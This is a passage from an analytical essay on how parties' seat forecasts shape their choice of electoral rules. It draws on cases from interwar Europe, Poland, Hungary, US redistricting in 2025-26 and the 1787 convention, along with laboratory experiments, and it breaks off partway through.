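In the late nineteenth century, today's rich democracies all elected their parliaments by plurality or majority rule. By 1919 Germany, Italy and all the small states of western Europe had switched to proportional representation, while Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not. Stein Rokkan suggested in 1970 that the old parties had adopted proportional representation to protect themselves from the workers who had just gained the vote. Boix (1999), in *Setting the Rules of the Game*, objected that this could not explain Britain, which gave workers the vote and acquired a large Labour Party without changing its system.

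Boix's explanation starts from people's dislike of wasting their votes. Under plurality rule, many will desert a party they like for a stronger one that can keep out a party they fear. They can only do this if they know which party is stronger.

Boix explains the reforms in Denmark and Sweden by the seats the old parties expected to win. In a simplified example, voters are spread evenly along a line from left to right, and at first only the right-hand half can vote. The Liberals and the Conservatives each win half of those voters. Then everybody gets the vote, and a new Socialist party wins the whole left-hand half. The Socialists now have 50 per cent of the vote, and the two old parties have 25 per cent each. Under plurality rule, the Socialists would win nearly everywhere. The other voters could compete by uniting behind one of the old parties, but the two are equally strong, so nobody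 can tell which to choose. Under proportional representation, each old party would keep about a quarter of the seats, so both want it.

If the Liberals are clearly larger than the Conservatives, Conservative voters will move to them to keep the Socialists out. Liberal leaders can foresee this, so they keep plurality rule and wait for their old rivals to lose their voters. Boix thinks this happened in Britain with the two parties' positions reversed. The Liberals had split during the First World War, and the Conservatives could expect to win the anti-Labour vote. By the 1930s the Conservatives were getting close to half of all votes, while the Liberals got slightly more than 6 per cent. Where the Socialists were weak, as in the United States and Canada, plurality rule mainly hurt the Socialists, and the old parties had no reason to change it.

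Much of continental Europe held a second round of voting in districts where nobody had won a majority. This helped anti-socialist voters unite, but one of the old parties would still have been wiped out. If they were equally strong, each had an even chance of surviving. Boix points out that even a party that disliked risk only very slightly would prefer proportional representation to those odds. The two factions dividing the provincial budget preferred an equal split to an election for the same reason.

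To test his explanation, Boix measured how hard each system makes it for a small party to win a seat. He used the *effective threshold*, which is roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of getting into parliament. It is 35 per cent when districts elect one member each, 17 per cent when they elect four, and 0.75 per cent when they elect a hundred. He then measured the threat to the old parties by multiplying the socialist share of the vote by the "effective number" of non-socialist parties, which weights parties by size. Two equal parties count as two, and a large party with a tiny rival counts as little more than one.

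Boix's draft of January 1999 covers 22 countries that were democracies for at least part of the interwar period. The threat to the old parties and the size of the country together account for 61 per cent of the variation in effective thresholds. With two non-socialist parties, raising the socialist vote from 10 to 40 per cent lowers the predicted threshold from 29.2 to 22.3 per cent. With six such parties, it falls from 24.6 to 3.8 per cent, though the last figure is very rough, with a standard error of 8.3 points. In Germany, the socialists had about 34 per cent of the vote just before the First World War, and the rest was split among the equivalent of six parties. The actual threshold there in 1919 was 1.84 per cent.

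Boix suggests that country size matters because minorities in very large countries tend to live together in particular provinces, where they can elect their own members under plurality rule, as French-speaking Canadians can. Religious and linguistic minorities in small countries are often scattered and would win very few seats under that rule. Boix estimates that a small, deeply divided country such as Switzerland should have an electoral threshold about 17 points lower than a homogeneous one such as Japan, and he thinks leaders there may have adopted proportional representation partly to keep the peace. A party that gives up seats to avoid a civil war is still choosing a system by its expected results, but its aim is not to maximise its seats.

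### Objections to Boix's account

Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) argued that proportional representation suited countries where employers and unions had invested together in training workers. Each side wanted a guarantee that a change of government would not undo their agreements, and proportional representation gave both a lasting voice in parliament. In their account, left and right could therefore both support it, and the old parties were not defending themselves against the left.

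They also criticised Boix's measure of how divided the old parties were, because it hardly distinguishes between two cases in which his theory predicts different systems. In a country with three equal non-socialist parties, the effective number of these parties is three. In a country where one party has 55 per cent of the non-socialist vote and nine others have 5 per cent each, it is about 3.1. Boix's theory predicts proportional representation in the first country and plurality rule in the second, where voters can easily see which party to unite behind.

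Kreuzer (2010), in *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, complained that political scientists often draw on history without reading historians carefully. He checked the evidence behind Boix's study and the one by Cusack and colleagues against historical work, and Boix's results held up better. Cusack and colleagues replied that Kreuzer's historical criticisms were largely incorrect. In his response, *Electoral Markets, Party Strategies, and Proportional Representation*, Boix (2010) re-examined how each party's interests had formed and how those interests were turned into law.

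Some of the history doesn't fit well with the idea that a ruling party chooses the electoral system. Swiss voters adopted proportional representation themselves in 1918, through a popular initiative. Sweden adopted it as part of a bargain. The Conservatives wanted proportional representation, the Liberals and Socialists wanted votes for all men, and each side got what it wanted most. Both sides acted out of a kind of self-interest, but a researcher who looked only at the electoral system could easily misread why the Liberals and Socialists voted for it.

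These countries also may not be 22 separate tests. Austria, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland all switched to proportional representation within about a year of the end of the war, and the Nordic countries had switched one after another over the previous decade or so. If politicians were copying their neighbours, or reacting to the same war and the same fear of revolution, there are far fewer than 22 independent cases. Different groups of scholars have used much the same set of countries to argue that the right imposed proportional representation to contain the left, that the left forced it on the right, and that both sides agreed on it. There are no other countries of the same kind on which to test these explanations.

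### Seat projections in the German Reichstag

Leemann and Mares (2014), in *The Adoption of Proportional Representation*, studied individual politicians rather than countries. The last parliament of the German Empire, elected in 1912, held a recorded vote on a bill to introduce proportional representation. The bill passed with 55 per cent of deputies in favour. Leemann and Mares compared each party's share of votes and seats in 1912 with its position on the reform.

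| Party | Share of votes, 1912 | Share of seats, 1912 | Position on proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 34.8% | 27.7% | For |
| Catholic Centre Party | 16.8% | 22.9% | Against |
| National Liberals | 13.6% | 11.3% | For |
| Free Liberals | 13.1% | 10.6% | For |
| Conservatives | 11.6% | 14.1% | Against |

German politicians also had seat projections. The interior ministry calculated that under proportional representation the Conservatives would lose eight seats compared with 1912, and the Centre Party stood to lose 32. An estimate based on the 1907 election showed the Social Democrats rising from 43 seats to 117. All five parties took the side one would expect from these figures or from their 1912 results.

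Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random guess at which two of the five parties would be the opponents would have been right one time in ten. The parties also differed in many other ways. The Social Democrats wanted to overturn much of the existing order, while the Conservatives wanted to preserve it, and each might have taken the position it did even with no seats at stake.

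Differences between deputies of the same party are more informative. Leemann and Mares found that a deputy was more likely to vote for the reform if the Social Democrats were strong in his district. This was true even of Centre Party deputies, whose party stood to lose from the reform. Centre deputies presumably had similar religious and constitutional beliefs, so these don't easily explain why those with strong socialist challengers were keener on a system without single-member districts. But these deputies may have been responding to their voters' opinions as well as to their own electoral chances, since voters in such districts probably had more sympathy for the reform.

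Leemann and Mares also estimated how many skilled workers lived in each district and found no relation between that number and how the district's deputy voted. This counts against the economic explanation offered by Cusack and colleagues.

It is harder to tell whether the German parties were acting on expected gains or past grievances. The political scientist Matthew Shugart has argued that parties turn against an electoral system more because it has disadvantaged them than because they have calculated what they would gain from another. The interior ministry based its projection on the previous results, so a party that had been disadvantaged in 1912 was also projected to do well under the new system. The Social Democrats had demanded proportional representation since 1891, long before the ministry made its projection. The two liberal parties took it up much later, after their share of seats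 had fallen below their share of votes.

A party that chooses an electoral system by the seats it expects to win will change its mind as soon as it sees a better forecast, but one that acts on old grievances will not, at least until it has fought another election.

### What parties choose when they cannot foresee the result

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that plurality rule tends to produce two large parties and that proportional representation allows many. Researchers had long treated the electoral system as the cause and the number of parties as the effect. In *It's parties that choose electoral systems (or Duverger's Law upside down)* (2005), Colomer argued that the number of parties also affects which electoral system a country adopts. He studied 219 elections in 87 countries since the nineteenth century and found that countries generally had many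 parties before they introduced proportional representation. Where a few parties dominated, they tended to set up majority systems.

This is what the seat-maximising model predicts, since many small parties could lose all their seats under plurality rule. But fair-minded politicians might also choose proportional representation. With two parties, plurality rule usually gives power to the one with more votes. With six, a party can win a district with 20 per cent of the vote, which even politicians who don't care about their own seats could find hard to defend. The timing Colomer found makes it unlikely that proportional representation created all those parties, but it doesn't show why they wanted it.

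Colomer, in *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*, sums up the usual pattern as "the large prefer the small and the small prefer the large". Large parties prefer small districts and small assemblies, which shut out competitors, and small parties prefer large ones, which let them in. He adds that a party sure of winning chooses a restrictive system because it expects to take everything, while a party that is unsure and dislikes risk chooses an inclusive one because it will keep some seats even if the election goes badly. Boix makes the same prediction for countries new to democracy, where nobody can guess how the parties will do.

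This is an example of the veil of uncertainty, with proportional representation in place of the neighbours' fire fund. But in Colomer's account, a ruling party will also choose an inclusive system if it is fairly sure it is about to lose. So parties can pass the same proportional representation law either because they cannot forecast the next election or because they expect to lose it.

Better forecasts would affect these two groups differently. Parties that expect to lose would still want proportional representation, but some that had wanted it only as insurance would find out that they were going to win and would stop wanting it. (Insurance can also mean leaving things alone. Pilet and Bol (2011), in *Party Preferences and Electoral Reform*, studied 84 parties in 13 reform debates and found that risk put some of them off changes that would have benefited them.)

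### Poland between 1989 and 2001

Polish politicians went from knowing very little about their support to knowing a great deal in about ten years, and they revised their electoral law several times along the way. Kenneth Benoit and Jacqueline Hayden studied five episodes in *Institutional Change and Persistence* (2004). For each one, they worked out how many seats a party could expect under the systems being discussed, given what it knew about its support at the time, and compared this with the system the party backed. Parties mostly backed the system that promised them more seats. (A party that chose between two systems by tossing a coin would do so half the time.)

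Poland's Communist government badly overestimated its popularity when it negotiated the first election law, in 1989. By 1991 dozens of new parties were competing, and few knew how many voters they had. Parliament adopted a very proportional system with hardly any barrier to small parties, as Colomer would expect, and 29 parties and groups won seats. Before the 1993 election, the larger parties introduced a threshold of 5 per cent for parties and 8 per cent for coalitions. About a third of that year's votes went to parties that won no seats.

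The 2001 change followed most directly from a forecast. Opinion polls put the Democratic Left Alliance, the successor to the Communists, so far ahead that it might win a majority on its own. About five months before the election, its opponents, who still controlled parliament, replaced the d'Hondt formula for turning votes into seats with a modified version of the Sainte-Laguë formula.

The two formulas can give different results from the same votes. For example, four parties might win 48, 22, 16 and 14 per cent of the vote in a district with seven seats. Under d'Hondt, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the seven largest numbers win seats. The biggest party has four of them (48, 24, 16 and 12) and the others have one each. Under the modified Sainte-Laguë method, officials divide by 1.4, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The biggest party then has three of the seven largest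 numbers (34.3, 16 and 9.6), so it loses its majority of the district's seats. The party with 22 per cent gains the seat.

The Alliance and its partner won 41 per cent of the vote and 216 of the 460 seats, 15 short of a majority. The next parliament, in which the Alliance was the largest party, restored d'Hondt.

The Alliance's opponents had competed under d'Hondt since 1993 and abandoned it when polls showed who would benefit. The Alliance had a reason to bring it back for as long as it expected to remain large. Either group could have defended its preference on principle, since Sainte-Laguë generally gives small and medium-sized parties more seats, while d'Hondt makes it easier to form a stable government.

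### When values and interests recommend the same system

Politicians who support an electoral system talk about fairness, stable government, or the bond between a member and a district, and sometimes they mean it. They seldom say they support it because it would give them more seats. Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp surveyed politicians in four countries for *Why Politicians Like Electoral Institutions* (2006). Politicians who had won under the existing rules were less keen to change them, but ideology and beliefs about democracy also helped predict what they wanted.

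Damien Bol reached a similar conclusion about parties in *Electoral Reform, Values and Party Self-Interest* (2016). He compared parties' positions on proposed electoral reforms in a range of rich democracies and found that their values helped explain which reforms they supported, even after he accounted for what they stood to gain.

Allowing for self-interest is difficult when a party's values and interests favor the same electoral system. A small environmental party may sincerely believe that every voter deserves equal weight, and it would also win more seats under proportional representation. Its support for that system is consistent with either motive. To tell the motives apart, a researcher needs parties whose values and interests conflict, such as a small party that believes in strong single-party government or a large one that believes in strict proportionality, and there are few of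 these. A party's interests may also have shaped its values, since members who have lost under plurality rule for thirty years have had a long time to consider its faults.

Historical records also cannot establish whether a party's endorsement was neutral, because they don't show what the party would have done if the polls had been reversed.

The historical record comes closest to isolating the effect of expected seats when a party's prospects change quickly but its stated ideals stay roughly the same. Boix notes that most Labour members of the British parliament favoured proportional representation until 1921. By 1923 and 1924, after Labour had overtaken the Liberals, an overwhelming majority opposed it. Labour's socialist programme had changed little, but plurality rule now threatened the Liberals instead of Labour.

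Canada's Liberal Party had a similar experience. In 2011 it won 19 per cent of the vote and 11 per cent of the seats. Its next leader, Justin Trudeau, promised that the 2015 election would be the last under plurality rule. The party won that election with just under 40 per cent of the vote and 54 per cent of the seats. Trudeau dropped the promise in 2017, saying that Canadians had not reached a consensus on a replacement system.

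Neither case is conclusive. Many of the Labour members of 1923 had not been in parliament two years earlier, so some of the change may have come from new members with different opinions. Trudeau had said that he preferred ranked ballots to proportional representation, and the parties did disagree. A party that gets close to power may also sincerely come to value strong government, having had little reason to think about it before. But the Labour members and Trudeau both lost interest in reform when the existing system started to work in their favour. The seat-maximising model predicts that timing, whereas under an explanation based on values it would be a coincidence or need a separate reason in each country.

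## Cases that vary the forecast: misjudged reforms, computer-drawn districts and constitutional conventions

Trudeau and the Labour members of 1923 could see which electoral system suited them. If that is why they lost interest in reform, we should expect politicians to choose rules in a more partisan way the better they can forecast the results. The new parties of eastern Europe in 1990 hardly knew how many votes they would get, while Texas legislators in 2025 knew how every neighbourhood had voted the year before.

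### Parties that misjudged their own interests

In *Strategic Fools* (2005), Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman studied how politicians choose electoral rules under extreme uncertainty. After the fall of communism, party leaders had to guess how many rivals would run, what voters wanted, and how an unfamiliar system would turn votes into seats. Andrews and Jackman concluded that leaders tried to pick rules that would help them but often got it wrong.

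Poland's Communists made a mistake of this kind in 1989, when they agreed to free elections for the Senate, the upper house, under a majority system. Solidarity, the opposition movement, won 99 of the 100 seats. A proportional system would have left the Communists with a sizeable minority.

*Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (Kaminski 2002) examined the Polish electoral laws of 1989 to 1993 and found that the parties' efforts at manipulation "were hardly rewarded". Kaminski compared the law each party supported with the law that would have given it the most seats, given how people later voted. The parties backed their best law only about as often as they backed its closest competitor. He blames a lack of technical expertise, biased polls, sudden shifts in opinion, and new parties and coalitions that formed after a law passed but before the election. For example, the threshold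 introduced in 1993 kept much of the divided right out of parliament, and the former Communists and their future coalition partner won about 66 per cent of the seats with 36 per cent of the vote.

Kaminski also found that manipulation became much more effective over time, as one would expect if parties were learning to forecast. But he describes them as seat-maximisers throughout, even when their forecasts were poor. Poor forecasts made their partisanship less successful without making them impartial.

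This matters for Buchanan's argument, which requires people to realise how little they know. A leader who wrongly believes her party has 40 per cent of the vote will choose an electoral system for the same partisan reasons as one who believes it correctly. Whether people can agree on a rule therefore depends more on how confident they are in their forecasts than on how accurate the forecasts are.

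### Parties that know they are uncertain

A party that recognises its uncertainty about a reform's effects may leave the rules alone. Pilet and Bol found that this caution was weaker among parties dissatisfied with the existing system, which were more willing to back a reform they expected to benefit from.

Suppose a contented governing party expects a reform to bring it ten more seats, but does nothing because it thinks the true figure could be anything from a loss of 30 to a gain of 50. A better model then narrows the range to a gain of between five and 15, and the party introduces a bill, although its average forecast and its motives haven't changed. On Pilet and Bol's account, better forecasts should have most effect on contented parties like this one, because discontented parties were already willing to take the risk.

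Uncertainty can also help large parties agree on a rule that harms small ones. *An economic model of strategic electoral rule choice under uncertainty* describes two or more large parties that want to govern and small parties that have no chance of winning. Suppose governing alone is worth 100 to a large party, losing is worth nothing, and the coalitions produced by proportional representation are worth 40 on average. If two large parties each have an even chance of winning under a more majoritarian system, each expects 50 from it, and they agree to adopt it. If a poll suggests that one of them has a 65 per cent chance, the other expects only 35 and refuses.

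The agreement in this model depends on uncertainty, as Buchanan would predict, but it disadvantages the small parties. The more votes small parties are likely to get, the more disproportional a rule the large parties choose. The large parties must also be fairly close in ideology, since whichever loses will have to live under the other's policies. Colomer instead expects uncertain parties to choose inclusive systems, because his parties mainly fear being shut out, while those in this model mainly want to govern alone. In both cases, uncertainty protects only those whose consent the reform needs.

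### Hungary's electoral law of 2011

Fidesz, Hungary's governing party at the time, used its two-thirds majority in 2011 to write a new electoral law without needing anyone else's votes. The law fills 106 of the 199 seats by plurality rule in single-member districts and the other 93 from party lists. It adds the votes of losing candidates to their parties' list totals, which helps parties that do badly in the districts. Unusually, it also adds the winner's surplus. If a candidate wins a district by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's list gains 15,000 votes and the winner's list gains 4,999.

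In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list votes and 133 seats, exactly enough for another two-thirds majority. It won two-thirds again in 2018 and 2022. In April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by a former Fidesz insider, won a little over half of the votes and, under the same law, more than two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz's share of the seats was much smaller than its share of the votes.

The law helped Fidesz in three elections and hurt it in the fourth. Brennan and Buchanan would point to how long the law lasted, since nobody in 2011 could have known who would be ahead in 2026. But that uncertainty did not lead Fidesz to write a law that would protect it if it lost. It may have given little weight to an election 15 years away, or assumed that it could always change the law again. It did redraw some districts in 2024, when Tisza was already a serious rival, and it kept the bonus for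 the winner.

### How software forecasts a district map

The most precise forecasts come from the United States, where state legislatures usually draw the districts for the House of Representatives, normally once a decade after the census. Drawing districts for party advantage is called gerrymandering. The mapmaker packs many of the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by huge margins, and spreads the rest too thinly to win elsewhere.

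Mapmaking software groups precincts, the small areas for which officials report election results, into connected districts of equal population. One common method then merges two neighbouring districts and splits the merged area along a random new line that leaves equal numbers of people on each side. Repeating this step produces thousands of legal maps. For each map, the program adds up the past votes in each district and counts the seats each party would have won. It can also shift every precinct's vote a few points towards one party and recount the seats, to show how the map would perform in a good or bad year.

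A court can use a collection of computer-drawn maps to detect a gerrymander. If 9,900 of 10,000 maps drawn without any party data give a party six or seven seats, and the legislature's map gives it nine, the legislature will struggle to call that an accident. The software also makes partisan choices easier, because a mapmaker can pick a nine-seat map from the same collection.

The mapmaker still has to decide how much to trust the forecast. Suppose the Reds have 55 per cent of the vote in a state with ten districts. An aggressive map gives them 55 per cent in every district, so they win all ten. A cautious map gives them 64 per cent in seven districts and 34 per cent in the other three, so they win seven. If they lose six points everywhere, the aggressive map gives them 49 per cent in every district and no seats, while the cautious map still gives them seven. If those are the only two possibilities,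 the aggressive map wins more seats on average as long as the chance of the six-point loss is below 30 per cent.

Uncertainty makes the Reds choose a less extreme map here, but the map is still unfair because it gives them 70 per cent of the seats for 55 per cent of the vote.

### What the new American maps were expected to do

In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Republican states to redraw their maps mid-decade to protect the party's narrow House majority. Texas went first. Texas Tribune (2025) applied the 2024 presidential vote to the proposed districts and found that Trump would have carried three more of them than under the existing map. The new map would also have improved Republicans' odds in two Democratic seats that he had already carried, for a total of five seats the party hoped to gain.

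That calculation uses the last election to predict the next. Brookings warned that the mapmakers had assumed a recent swing among Latino voters was permanent. Latinos in Texas had generally favoured Democrats by about 60 to 40, but in 2024 they favoured Trump by 55 to 44. The Republican senator Ted Cruz won them by only three points on the same day, which suggests that some of them were supporting Trump personally rather than his party.

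Republicans disagreed about the risk. Rodden describes in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* how enthusiasts in several states persuaded their colleagues that the party could gain safe seats without endangering the ones it had. Newspaper analyses seemed to support the enthusiasts, reporting that competitive seats fell from five to one in Florida and from two to none in Texas. But Rodden notes that Democrats were spending heavily in many of the supposedly safe seats, and that bettors considered several of them close.

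PBS reported that by June 2026 eight states had new maps designed to help Republicans, who thought they could win as many as 16 extra seats. Democrats hoped for up to six from new maps in California and Utah. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that to win a majority under both parties' new maps, Democrats needed to improve on their 2024 presidential margin by 4.9 points, up from 3.1 under the old maps.

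The forecasts then worsened for Republicans. Courts blocked the Missouri map, and Trump's approval fell. Two weeks before the election, party strategists expected to win between seven and 12 of the 15 remaining seats, according to *Republicans see shrinking boost from redistricting* (Nichols, 2026).

| State | Republican gains expected in early summer | Gains expected in October | Targeted seats won in November |
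|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Florida | 4 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Ohio | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Alabama | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | 1 | 1 | Runoff pending |
| Missouri | 1 | Map blocked | Map blocked |
| Total | 16 | 7 to 12 | 2, with one runoff |

Republicans won only two of the 15 seats, according to a CNN count quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026). News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026) reported that the Democrat Shomari Figures won nearly 54 per cent of the vote in an Alabama district that the legislature had redrawn against him. Democrats gained all six seats they had hoped for in California and Utah. Nationally, they won the popular vote by more than 14 points and took at least 260 of the 435 seats.

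### Whether the maps backfired

Americans use the word "dummymander" for a gerrymander that loses seats for the party that drew it. In North Carolina, Republicans held ten of the 14 seats and drew a map to win 11. Democrats kept the seat the map targeted and took at least six others. CNN concluded that Republicans had spread their voters too thinly and had lost seats overall because of the redrawing.

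But a party that loses seats on a new map might have lost them on the old one too. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the changes. He compared each North Carolina district's result with its 2024 presidential vote and found a median swing of about 17.4 points towards the Democrats. When he applied that swing to the old districts, Democrats again won ten of the 14. In Texas, the redrawing had not weakened Republicans in the two seats they lost, so they would probably have lost those anyway.

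Trende calls the method imperfect. Members running in unfamiliar districts may have lost some of their personal following, and a Supreme Court ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act may have raised Black turnout. Still, other analysts reached similar conclusions. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only the North Carolina map had backfired, "if only barely". *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) suggests that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps.

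CNN's count of two out of 15 measures how badly the seat forecasts failed, but it is a poor guide to whether redrawing helped the party that did it. The software described the districts well but could not predict the size of the national swing. A legislator choosing between two maps only needs to know which will give her party more seats, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the result and still be good enough to make the choice of a rule partisan. In most of these states the forecasts seem to have been right about which map was better for the party, or at least not wrong, though Trende concedes that an even safer map might have beaten both in North Carolina.

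The longer record also suggests that the party controlling redistricting usually gains seats. *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress* (Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan, 2025) compares states over two decades and finds that where Republicans controlled redistricting, their share of House seats was 8.2 percentage points higher over the next three elections. For Democrats, the effect was statistically significant only in large states.

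### Politicians and voters who turned down an advantage

Legislators with good forecasts did not always use them to help their party. In December 2025 the Indiana Senate rejected a map that would probably have given Republicans all nine of the state's House seats, two more than they held. The vote was 31 to 19, with more than half of the Republican senators opposed despite pressure from Trump. Some may have thought it wrong to redraw districts in the middle of a decade, while others may have worried about losing safe seats or facing angry constituents.

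Missouri voters rejected their legislature's Republican map by 62 per cent to 38 in November 2026, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Unless a great many Trump supporters did not vote, some must have voted against a map that would have helped their party.

California's voters had earlier given the job of drawing congressional districts to an independent commission, which is a way of agreeing on a procedure without knowing which party its maps will favour. In November 2025, 64 per cent of them voted to replace the commission's map with one that the Democratic legislature had drawn to gain five seats. They were responding to Texas's redistricting, and many probably saw their vote as self-defence. A person can sincerely support a neutral commission on condition that the other side uses one too, but the forecast of Republican gains in Texas was then enough to end that support.

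### The American convention of 1787

The delegates who wrote the American constitution settled both broad and specific questions in the same summer, so their decisions can be compared. The political scientist Calvin Jillson studied the recorded votes, in which each state's delegation cast a single vote. In *Constitution Making* (1988), he found that delegations voted on principle when the question was broad, such as how strong the national government should be or how its branches should check one another. They divided according to their states' interests on specific questions, such as how many representatives each state should have.

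A delegate from Delaware could easily predict how the rules on representation would affect his state. The constitution initially gave Virginia ten of the 65 seats in the House and Delaware one, while each had two in the Senate. He would have found it much harder to predict whether Delaware would do better under one president or the three-person executive that some delegates wanted, so he would have had to rely mostly on his views about good government.

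This is close to what Buchanan's theory predicts, and it avoids comparing eighteenth-century Americans with twentieth-century Poles. But ease of forecasting wasn't the only difference between the broad questions and the specific ones. Delaware may have had no particular interest in the number of presidents, and then its delegates would have argued about principle even with a perfect forecast. We can't tell from the votes whether a state had an interest that nobody could foresee or had no interest at all.

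The delegates also made bad forecasts. Several southerners supported regular censuses partly because they expected population to move south and west, which would give the South more seats. The North grew faster instead, and by 1860 the free states had a large majority in the House. As in Poland, a mistaken belief about who would benefit helped people agree.

### Tests of the constitutional veil

Americans can amend almost any part of the US Constitution, with two main exceptions. No amendment made before 1808 could change its protection of the slave trade or a related limit on taxes, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Everyone at the convention knew which states each exception would benefit. Delegates from those states did not trust future majorities to keep the bargain, so they protected it from amendment.

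Bryan Caplan argued in his Econlib post that most constitutional rules are like this, though he accepted that a veil may cover some. He proposed testing the claim on Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced King John to accept in 1215. He had never read it, so neither his theory nor Buchanan's could have been adjusted to fit it. He planned to go through its 37 paragraphs with his readers and publish his coding so that others could check whether it was fair.

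One reader objected that the barons had forced a king to grant the charter, so nobody would expect the veil to explain it. A modern constitution chosen more or less democratically would be a better test. Caplan's question also allows only two answers, and many rules fit both. A guarantee of free speech, for example, protects both whoever loses the next election and newspapers that already exist.

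Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob took a more systematic approach in their edited collection *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (2015). Their project developed a codebook for classifying what constitutions contain, to measure how much the drafters could foresee. This allows comparison across many countries, but a finished constitution is risky evidence of what its drafters could foresee. If a researcher treats strong minority protections as a sign that the drafters were uncertain, she can't then use the same protections to show that uncertainty makes drafters generous. She needs separate evidence of what they expected, such as earlier election results or their letters.

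### How far the comparison can go

Together, the cases only partly support the claim that better forecasts make people more partisan. Polish parties were already seeking advantage when they could barely forecast, and better information mainly made them more successful at it. In the United States, software gave legislators detailed options for gaining an advantage, and most of those with the power to use them did. Indiana's senators are the clearest exception. Only the convention of 1787 suggests that people who could not connect a rule to their own interests argued about something else, and that evidence has the gap described above.

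Nobody assigned these forecasts at random. Texas legislators in 2025 had better data than the Polish parliament of 1991, but they also had a president pressing them to act, a national majority of only a few seats to defend, and federal courts that no longer heard complaints about partisan gerrymandering. Any of these could have made them more partisan even with no better data. Politicians also seek out forecasts when they already intend to use them, so partisanship may be as much a cause of good forecasts as a result of them. Kaminski's comparison over time has a similar weakness, because Polish parties were gaining experience of elections as well as better polls. To isolate the effect of a forecast, a researcher would have to randomly choose who sees one before choosing a rule.

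## Laboratory experiments: choosing a rule before and after learning one's own stake

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly decide which participants know how a rule will affect them before they choose it. They can also give the same person a different stake and see whether she changes her mind, whereas they can't rerun a vote in the German Reichstag with the seat projections reversed.

In most of these experiments, volunteers sit at computers in small groups, and each group has to make a decision that will earn some members more money than others. Before the decision, each member privately chooses the rule she wants the group to use. In one condition she chooses before learning her own payoffs (an ex ante choice), and in the other she already knows them (an interim choice). A computer then picks a member at random and applies the rule she chose. Economists call this a random dictator,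 and they like it because it gives people no reason to choose strategically. A member's choice has an effect only if the computer picks her, and then she gets the rule she asked for.

### A vote, a veto or a coin toss

Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, put 150 people, mostly students in Mannheim, into groups of three. Each group had to accept or reject a project. In some sessions, each member was equally likely to lose €3, lose €1, gain €1 or gain €3 from it. Other sessions included a possible gain or loss of €7. If the group rejected the project, nobody gained or lost anything.

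In each round, members chose between two of four rules: majority voting, tossing a coin, rejecting the project outright, and the AGV mechanism. Under the last, members state what the project is worth to them, and the group accepts it if the total is positive. Each member also pays or receives money according to how much her statement is likely to help or harm the others. In theory this gives everyone a reason to tell the truth, so the group accepts exactly those projects that benefit it overall.

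For twelve rounds, members chose a rule before they knew their own gain or loss. About three-quarters of their choices went to the rule that should earn the group more money. For another six rounds, they knew their gain or loss first. Hoffmann and Renes estimate from their regressions that when one of the two rules on offer was outright rejection, members who would lose from the project chose it 85 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the sums at stake. Members who would gain chose it less than 10 per cent of the time, a split the same people had not shown in the earlier rounds.

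Outright rejection works as a veto, and in some sessions a member could avoid losing €1 by using it to deny someone else €7. Members who stood to lose only €1 used the veto less consistently than those with more to lose, but they still chose it in an estimated 65 to 96 per cent of cases.

When the alternative to voting was a coin toss, however, most of the losers preferred to vote, as did most of those who would gain. If gains and losses are equally likely, a member of a group of three gets her way three times in four by majority vote, as Ruth did in the flat, and only half the time by tossing a coin. Some informed people still chose the coin over rules that would have earned the group more. They did so 12 to 17 per cent of the time when gains and losses were symmetrical, and up to about 40 per cent of the time in other sessions. A few of them had a good reason, because in one version three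 of the four possible values were losses, so a member who would gain €7 could expect the others to outvote her more often than not.

Whether informed people will agree to a procedure therefore depends partly on what happens if they refuse. Someone who expects to lose a vote will usually prefer to keep a safe status quo, but she may accept the vote if the alternative is a gamble she could also lose. Forecasts should reduce agreement most when each side has a safe fallback.

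The members also learned from experience. In the symmetrical sessions, each group should have earned an average of €1.59 a round under the AGV mechanism, but earned only €1.18, mainly because some people misreported their values. Under majority voting, groups earned €1.34, fairly close to the €1.50 that theory predicts. When members later chose between rules, actual earnings under each rule predicted their choices better than theoretical earnings did. Members took about a dozen rounds to discover which rules worked against them, the kind of delay that Riker thought makes rules last.

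### Voting power for one's own group

In the Council of the European Union, each country sends one minister, and the voting system determines which combinations of countries can pass a law. Experts disagree about how much more power a large country should have than a small one. Weber (2014), in *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, asked 223 people in Amsterdam to choose between such systems for groups of 1 to 27 members. A computer cast each group's vote as the majority of its members wished. Each participant earned €12.50 if the final result was the one she wanted.

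One kind of system followed the mathematician Lionel Penrose's rule that a group's voting power should rise with the square root of its size, so a group four times as large would have twice the power. Another kind made power proportional to size, and a third followed no principle. Participants saw only diagrams of the winning combinations, so nobody could choose a system because its theory sounded good.

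People who did not know which group they would join chose the proportional system over Penrose's about 62 per cent of the time. They did this even in a treatment where both systems paid almost exactly the same on average, so higher average pay can't have been the reason.

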